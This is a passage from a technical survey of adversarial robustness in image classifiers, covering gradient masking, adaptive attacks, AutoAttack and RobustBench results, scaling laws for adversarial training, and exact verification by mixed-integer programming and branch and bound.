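Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction. The ratio therefore approximates the number of directions that account for most of the variance, even when the samples vary slightly in others.

| Images of one class | Numbers per image | Participation ratio |
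|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary WideResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | more than 130,000 |

CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions, gave similar results. Its samples for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters looked like noise and spread out in more than 135,000 directions.

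Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as accuracy under AutoAttack rose, though the networks were not trained to reduce it. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, showed the same trend. Its value was at least 500 for the ordinary network, about 150 for the most robust ones, and 20 to 24 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why adversarial examples exist. If the images classified as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will have one close by. They illustrate this with a simplified set shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

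$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-r\Big)^2,$$

where r is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid does not cover. The difference between two random colour values has a variance of 1/6, so each such direction adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid but only 2 for one with 3,060 dimensions. For real networks, they measured how far the search moved from its starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the sets with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest.

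A few samples from the most robust networks looked like real objects. In a network with 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, people could make out horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In one with 60.0% accuracy, dogs and horses were recognisable, with ratios of 289 to 307. A network with 43.2% accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Most samples from the other classes looked like noise even in very robust networks. The search failed for dogs in one robust network and for horses in another, so the averages leave out two cases from classes that gave recognisable samples in other networks.

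### Are photographs a fair stand-in for what people accept?

The comparison with people depends on treating natural photographs as the human equivalent of a perceptual manifold. But a person would also confidently recognise a cat in drawings, cartoons and pictures in the wrong colours, and including these would raise the human figure by an unknown amount.

People also recognise objects through a good deal of noise. Noise can move an image in any direction, so the set of images people accept technically has the full number of dimensions. But the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variation. Suppose ImageNet photographs have a ratio of 20 and are typically 130 apart. Adding random noise with an l2 size of 30, which people can tolerate, would raise the ratio only to about 24, so tolerance of noise explains very little of the gap.

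A more serious concern is that Salvatore and colleagues started their search from pure noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, the final samples are almost the same noise, and their ratio stays almost as high. The figure of 3,060 therefore partly reflects the starting point, and starting from photographs might give a far lower number. The starting point also accounts for some of the relation between dimension and distance, since samples that barely move keep the high dimension of the noise.

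The threshold of 0.9 complicates comparisons between networks too. On CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, ordinary networks often give the right class a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give it 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's set, which may explain some of the drop from 3,060 to 250.

Despite these objections, even very robust networks confidently assign noise-like images to most classes. Feather and colleagues found a similar mismatch between networks and people when they asked people directly. Estimating the dimension of the human set would be much harder, because the search needs gradients. Feather and colleagues point out that nobody can yet generate metamers for human vision, since that would require access to the brain's internal responses and parameters.

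## Measuring robustness by attack

A robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and researchers often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. Commonly, one team would propose a defence and report high accuracy against a standard attack such as PGD, then another team would write a better attack and the accuracy would collapse. Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up through several rounds of such attacks without having a formal proof.

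### Gradients that mislead the attack

PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change an image, so it fails when the gradient is missing or wrong, a problem called gradient masking. The harmful changes still exist, but the attack can't find them. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a value nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still push values across the thresholds.

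In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways in which the design of a defence causes this, and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or from imprecise arithmetic. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its answer, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. For rounding, it is enough to pretend that the step returns its input unaltered.
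- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices that the defence makes each time it runs. A single gradient reflects only one set of choices, so the attacker averages over many.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, in which the slopes shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. The attacker approximates the chain or rewrites the problem in terms of another variable.

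The averaging method is called expectation over transformation. If t is a random transformation of the image and f is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The average of n gradients, each from a fresh random draw, therefore estimates the direction that works best across all the draws.

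Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine came with proofs, but their designers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over random choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

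Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack that uses no gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.

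None of the five signs of masking should appear if the gradient attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker who can change a picture without limit could replace all of it, so accuracy should fall to zero. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the five signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this when they proposed the list.

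### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Almost no designers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To check whether the results had become trustworthy, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences from recent leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose the defences to illustrate a range of ideas, and lowered the accuracy of all 13 well below what the designers had reported. They needed no new techniques. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

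One of the 13 defenses, k-winners-take-all, was meant to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the k largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which numbers are kept, so the loss jumps around and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The accuracy under attack of an adversarially trained network with this component fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

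A poorly chosen attack objective made another defence look more robust than it was. The defence had a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to hold. But the designers' attack raised the score of the highest-scoring detector among the wrong classes, which might not be the detector for the class the classifier had chosen. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the classifier choose a particular wrong class and then raised the score from that class's detector. Their attack tried every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

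The next table gives some results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 8/255. The first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | What it does | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
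| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest numbers in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the scores over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |

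Most defences have failed these re-tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tried in 2017, and that later re-tests broke seven of nine defences and then thirteen of thirteen. None of these groups was a random sample, and breaking a defence did not always reduce its accuracy under attack to zero. Mixup inference fell only to about the level of its underlying network, 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues say that they showed the testing to be inadequate, and that some of the ideas behind the defences may still have merit.

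They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) suggests that this conclusion was a little too strong. Its program searches combinations of components from known adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. Such a search can still miss a weakness that takes a new idea to exploit.

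### Why adversarially trained networks mostly survived

The two ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The designers of the other, a variant, had claimed only about 16% at half the usual perturbation limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not get it much lower.

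Adversarial training doesn't change the network's structure. It adds no rounding, randomness or long loop, so the gradient stays informative and PGD works as intended. Mądry and colleagues reported that PGD succeeded on more than half of the test images, so the robustness they claimed was modest because they had tested it with a strong attack. The training also uses much the same attack as the test, so a later attack has to improve on PGD. Many PGD runs had already ended at similar losses, which suggested that the room for improvement was limited.

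This protection depends on the attack used in training, and it suffers when the defence disrupts that attack too. The network with thermometer encoding was trained against a version of PGD that worked poorly on the encoding, and it learned to resist only that version. Its accuracy under attack was 30%, well below that of plain adversarial training. ME-Net's was 32%, also below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training is a related failure.

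Even sound adversarially trained networks lose a little accuracy under attack whenever the attacks improve. A public version of Mądry and colleagues' network had a reported accuracy under attack of 47.0%, which AutoAttack later lowered to 44.0%.

### AutoAttack

Most of these failures came from badly chosen or tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needs no tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD.

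The first is PGD's fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and searches more finely later.

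The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 never changes which class wins. But it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for roughly this reason, and 41.2% with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this second loss is

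$$\text{difference of logits ratio} = -\,\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}.$$

If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the value is −2/5, or −0.4. With scores of 6,000, 4,000 and 1,000 it is still −0.4. The value becomes positive once the answer is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
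3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, instead of the highest loss within a limit. It also runs once for each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. It gets 5,000 tries per image.

An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one. One defence in Croce and Hein's test had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Another had 2.1% under the first, 58.1% under FAB and 71.4% under Square Attack.

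Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. For the best-known adversarially trained networks, the drop was usually three to five points.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, to be followed by other tests. The k-winners-take-all defence shows AutoAttack's limits. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack of one network with this defence from 52.4% to 18.5%, which made the defence look weak but still partly robust. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for the same defence reduced accuracy to almost zero.

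### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep that figure reliable, it accepts only networks that meet three conditions:

- They have gradients that are generally not zero. Otherwise the test would have to rely on attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker.
- They give the same output every time for the same input. With a random network, even the meaning of "correct under attack" becomes unclear, since the answer to one image can vary.
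- They do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because that makes gradients hard to calculate.

The leaderboard's organisers test only some defences, because a test of all of them would be unreliable. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard therefore lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

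Huang and colleagues point out that the competitive networks on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. This is partly because the benchmark's rules exclude most of the alternatives. An excluded defence may still be strong, but measuring its robustness takes much more work.

### A recent case of misleading randomness

The old problem persists in a recent classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) looked for a way to get robustness with little computation and without adversarial training. They add random noise to an image, pass it through a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed, and take the activations from one of its inner layers. They train only a small classifier on these activations. One version had 81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a reported 46% under AutoAttack.

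The same version had lower accuracy under Auto-PGD alone (33.4%) than under AutoAttack, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and counts an image as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds, so accuracy under AutoAttack should have been no higher on the same images. Randomness can explain the discrepancy. An attack may find a change that works with one draw of noise but fails with the next, and the image is then counted as correctly classified.

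Huang and colleagues repeated the test with gradients averaged over the noise, and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also tested a similar classifier with the noise held fixed, which makes averaging unnecessary. It resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. Diffusion models seem to provide some robustness, though much less than first appeared. Yagoda and colleagues had already ranked their method below the best adversarially trained networks and recommended it mainly because it needed little computation.

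### The best current figures

When Bunzel checked RobustBench in July 2026, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 was 75.28%. Amini and colleagues achieved it with MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. All 98 robust networks in that task date from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues' best network, from 2026, is more accurate than the MeanSparse network on clean images but less accurate under attack.

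| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, public version | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, vision transformer | 95.1% | 72.0% |

So even the leading network fails on about a quarter of the test images.

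For ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is half as large, at 4/255. In Croce and Hein's test, an early adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 30 robust networks that Bunzel collected average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% under attack. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 76.3% and 56.4% with a modern convolutional network.

These figures are averages over a test set, so they do not show how easily the weakest cases fail. Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for such cases in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They picked CIFAR-10 training images that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, gave them the label of the most likely wrong class, and trained a network adversarially with these images making up 1% of the data. They then attacked the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel, and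 brought back the original label for 91.1% of them. An ordinary attack on correctly classified images worked on 36.8%.

The comparison is somewhat biased in the audit's favor because the researchers chose images that were likely to be fragile, and because the original label was also the true one, which the rest of the training data supports. An attacker might not be able to defeat 91% of ordinary images, but the result shows that a network can be far more fragile on some images than its average robustness suggests.

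### How far scaling could go

The leading results came from larger networks and more generated images, which raises the question of how much further this approach can improve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out a scaling law for adversarial training, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of generated images at seven levels of quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and an FID of 0 means there is no difference between the two by this measure.

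One of their formulas, slightly rewritten, is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{r}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{s},$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third does not shrink with either. It is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited data, and only better images can lower it, down to E when the FID is 0.

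According to the law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. A hundred times more computation should go into a network about 9 times larger and a dataset about 11 times larger. By this standard, the previous record holder was too big for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7%. With a larger budget they reached 73.7%. The law had predicted these improvements, so they are good evidence for it at that scale.

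The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Converting the remaining loss into accuracy shows that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect data and no limit on size. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the study's best network, and it would occupy 25,000 of the processors then in use for the largest AI models for about 3,000 years.

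The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from extrapolating a curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the data, to a point near where the curve flattens. There, a small error in the estimated ceiling changes the required computation enormously. The experiments also covered only one family of networks, one dataset and one basic training recipe. A safer conclusion is that making WideResNets bigger, with the same recipe, will not close the gap with any realistic amount of computation.

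Scaling up ordinary training does not seem to be an easy way to make networks robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used no gradients and had no size limit, and they included geometric patterns laid over the images, digital corruptions and changes of artistic style, so the results are not comparable with AutoAttack figures. Ten times more data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points in the attacks' average success rate, and ten times more weights with a drop of 13.4 points. The larger networks also tended to be trained on more data, so each figure probably reflects some of the effect of both.

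### When the attack changes what people see

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from test images that nobody should be expected to get right. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same with the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, also classified the attacked versions.

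People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each of the three raters dropped by at least 21%. The researchers assumed that people would have been right about all of the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which implies that the raters were right about 64% of the remaining images. GPT-4 was right about 44% of them, for an overall accuracy of 85.31%.

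The researchers counted an image as still valid if at least two of its four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to show the labelled object clearly. Gaziv and colleagues had found that a robust network can be used to compute changes to ImageNet pictures that alter what people see, even when the changes are small in l2 norm compared with the distance between two photographs. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the standard l-infinity limit is apparently large enough to allow such changes.

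Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The invalid images therefore account for much of the estimated human error but little of the gap between the network and people, which is about 17 points with or without them.

The study was small and its estimates are rough. The raters belonged to the team and knew what the images were for. They did not see the other 7,371 images, some of which may also be hard for people, so 90.46% is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement. The attack targeted the network, so the figure does not describe how people would do against an attack on human vision. The human estimate matches the ceiling in the scaling law, which is suggestive, but two rough numbers near 90% could agree by chance.

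The invalid images complicate the argument by Yang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. To score perfectly on the benchmark, such a classifier would have to keep labelling a picture "horse" even when people now see it as something else.

Later results are consistent with this picture but do not settle it. MeanSparse scores 1.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network with the same architecture, but it is still almost 15 points below the predicted ceiling, so it does not test the ceiling. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is less certain because it assumes the old recipe. With the same number of generated images, Huang and colleagues' vision transformer did better under attack than the WideResNet-70-16 in the table, so better designs can evidently provide some of the robustness that the scaling law would attribute to more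 computation. A higher score would not fix the problem of invalid images, which results from the limit of 8/255 and the way the benchmark assigns labels. Deleting the same 727 images would not correct a newer network's score either, because AutoAttack changes images differently for each network, and people would have to inspect the new ones.

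## Why surviving attacks is not a proof

When AutoAttack fails to change a network's answer to an image, either no allowed change to the image would alter the answer, or one would and the attack missed it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, contrasts such a failed attack with a certificate, which covers every change in the perturbation set, whether or not a search would have found it.

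### Lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss

The argument has four steps:

1. Robustness on an image depends on the largest loss that any allowed change can cause.
2. An attack returns one allowed change. The loss there cannot exceed the largest loss, so it is a lower bound on the worst case.
3. Ruling out harmful changes requires an upper bound, a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the perturbation set.
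4. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the change that the attack found. It therefore minimises a lower bound, and only on the training images.

De Palma and colleagues set out the same relation in formulas. If δ′ is the change that the attack found, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta', y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \text{verifier's bound}.$$

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this relation to classify training methods. Adversarial training minimises the quantity on the left, and certified training minimises the one on the right.

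The loss under attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it does not limit how high the worst-case loss can be. If training reduces the loss on an attacked image from 2.0 to 0.3, the worst-case loss on that image is at least 0.3, but it could still be 5.0. Even if every attack during training had found the worst change, a low loss on the training images would not guarantee a low loss on new ones, as robust overfitting shows. A verifier avoids this second problem because anyone can run it on a new image after training.

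The order of certified, true and empirical robust accuracy follows from the same relation, written for margins:

$$\text{verifier's bound} \;\le\; \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\text{margin}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \text{margin}(x+\delta').$$

If one of these numbers is positive, so are those to its right.

### A one-neuron example

A very small network shows how an attack can miss a harmful change. It has one input value x, two classes and a single ReLU neuron, and its margin is

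$$\text{margin} = 1 - 4\max(0,\; x-0.7).$$

The original input is 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere from −1 to 1. The neuron's output is zero and the margin is 1 until x exceeds 0.7. The margin then falls, reaching zero at x = 0.95 and −0.2 at x = 1, so the network is not robust.

PGD starts at a random point between −1 and 1. If the start is below 0.7, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move and the margin stays at 1. If the start is above 0.7, PGD follows the gradient to x = 1 and succeeds. That interval covers 0.3 of a range of length 2, so a random start succeeds 15% of the time. The probability that ten independent starts all fail is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

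If the 4 in the formula is changed to a 3, the smallest margin is 0.1 and the network is robust. But an attack that starts below 0.7 finds a margin of 1 and a gradient of zero on both networks, so its failure does not show which of the two networks is being attacked.

A short calculation can distinguish the two networks. Since x is at most 1, the neuron's output is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 in the original network and at least 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1 in the altered one. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The failed attack gives a lower bound of 0.31 on the worst-case loss of both networks. The margins give upper bounds of 0.80 for the original and 0.64 for the altered one. Only the altered network's upper bound is below 0.69, the loss at which the answer can change.

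With a single input value, more random starts or a test of both ends of the range would soon find the failure, but neither method scales well. Suppose there are ten input values and the neuron switches on only when all ten are above 0.7. (An ordinary network can do this, because a few extra ReLU neurons can pick out the smallest value.) A random start then lands in that region about once in 170 million tries. The number of combinations of endpoints to test doubles with each additional value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

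### What similar peaks do and do not support

Mądry and colleagues took the similar losses at the ends of their 100,000 PGD runs per image as evidence that PGD rarely misses much.

If 100,000 independent starts never reach a much higher peak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to one. Running PGD again on the same image is then a poor use of time, and a similar gradient attack will probably do little better. But close agreement between runs doesn't rule out a higher peak that is hard to find. In the example with ten input values, there is a more than 99.9% chance that all 100,000 starts would miss the failure and end with a margin of exactly 1.

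For small networks, exact verifiers can measure how often PGD misses an attack that exists. Tjeng and colleagues checked a network adversarially trained on MNIST digits with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. PGD produced a wrong answer for 9.03% of the test images, including the 4.02% that the network got wrong without any change. The verifier found that the exact figure was 9.74%, so PGD had missed 71 of the 974 vulnerable images, or about one in 14.

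The gap was much larger for a network trained with a provable bound and tested at a limit of 0.4, where PGD found errors on 39.22% of the images and the verifier on 48.98%. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the smallest harmful change was just within the limit. Mądry and colleagues' inference was therefore roughly right for the adversarially trained network, but wrong for some images.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from an annual contest for verifiers. One of the 13 programs was a deliberately simple baseline that runs PGD and then tries an easy proof. On a set of 1,080 questions about adversarially trained text classifiers, its PGD search found all 662 failures that the best verifiers found. On another set, SoundnessBench, it found none, while the winning program,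 α,β-CROWN, found 45. The SoundnessBench networks were built with harmful changes hidden where PGD would struggle to find them. The result shows that failures PGD misses can exist, but it is little evidence of how often normal training produces them.

De Palma and colleagues note that many people consider resistance to a strong set of attacks sufficient for practical purposes, but that the possibility of an unseen attack is harder to accept when safety is at stake.

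### Why exact checking is hard

An alternative to searching for the worst case is to compute it exactly. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) discusses the result. Solutions to such a problem are easy to check, since anyone can run the network on a supposedly harmful image and see whether the answer is wrong. But deciding whether any such image exists is as hard as a large family of well-known problems, and nobody has a method that solves all of them quickly.

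One of these puzzles is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of logical rules can all hold at once. Each rule combines three conditions, as in "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind, written as ReLU networks. They also illustrate why checking a network is so hard.

To translate a puzzle, let an input of 1 mean "true" and an input of 0 mean "false". The rule above fails only if A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. A single neuron can detect this:

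$$\max(0,\; C - A - B).$$

Each rule has a neuron that outputs 1 if the rule fails and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these outputs and uses other neurons to reject inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the total zero without being rejected.

Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, which is the same as an l-infinity limit of 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. A program that could quickly answer every question about what happens within such a limit could therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

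NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many individual cases are much easier. Four programs solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had between 2 and 100 variables each. Fifty of the puzzles had a solution, and the PGD-based baseline found one for only 34 of them.

### Splitting neurons into on and off

Exact verifiers rely on a ReLU neuron always being either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. Once a verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find the smallest margin exactly. This is difficult because the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

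#### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided neuron a switch b, which must be 0 for off or 1 for on. Let z be the neuron's input and h its output. Let l and u be numbers that z cannot go below or above for any allowed change to the image, with l negative and u positive. The following conditions then describe the neuron exactly:

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,b,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-b),\qquad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

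If b = 0, the third condition becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0 as well, the output must be zero. If b = 1, the fourth condition becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z as well, the output must equal the input.

The verifier gives a general-purpose solver these conditions for the whole network, the limits on how far the image can change, and the requirement that some wrong class has the highest score. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of them, those values include an image that the network misclassifies. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is robust on the original image within those limits.

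Many neurons need no switch. If l is zero or more, the neuron is on for every allowed change, and if u is zero or less, it is always off. These neurons are called stable, and the rest unstable. Tighter bounds make more neurons stable but take longer to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with quick, rough bounds and refine them only where that could help.

The tightness of the bounds greatly affects the running time. For one MNIST network, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. Replacing each neuron's bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, raised it to 4,598 seconds.

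#### Branch and bound

The best programs in the 2026 competition combine fast bounds with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. To get a fast bound, a verifier can let the switch b take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier but allows some outputs that the real neuron cannot produce. For example, if l = −1, u = 1 and z = 0, the real output is 0, but setting b to 0.5 allows any output from 0 to 0.5. These extra outputs can make the bound on the margin too low but never too high, so a positive bound is still a proof.

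A typical verifier then works as follows:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a harmful change, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop, because the image is safe.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and divide the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Repeat the process for each case until there is a proof for all of them, a harmful change turns up, or time runs out.

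Each split narrows the inputs that the verifier has to consider, which tightens the bounds on other neurons. For example, take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and the following margin:

$$\text{margin} = 1 - 2\max(0,\,x) + 2\max(0,\,x-0.4).$$

A rough bound treats the two neurons separately. The output of max(0, x) is at most 1, and that of max(0, x − 0.4) is at least 0, so the margin is at least 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. This doesn't prove that the margin is positive. The bound is loose because no single x produces both of those outputs.

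Splitting on the neuron max(0, x − 0.4) solves the problem. If it is off, x is at most 0.4 and the margin is at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it is on, x is at least 0.4, so both neurons are on and the margin is 1 − 2x + 2(x − 0.4) = 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust.

Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. In practice every verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one leaves some images undecided.

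### What verifiers found on adversarially trained networks

The table gives results for networks trained mainly by adversarial training. "Broken" means the verifier found a harmful change. For the MNIST networks, it also includes images that the network got wrong without any change. The competition rows give the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Source | Network | Size | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
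| Tjeng and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST, limit 0.1 | 400 neurons | 90.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST, limit 0.1 | 4,804 neurons | 92.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Two text classifiers, 1,080 questions | 128 neurons each | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0% |
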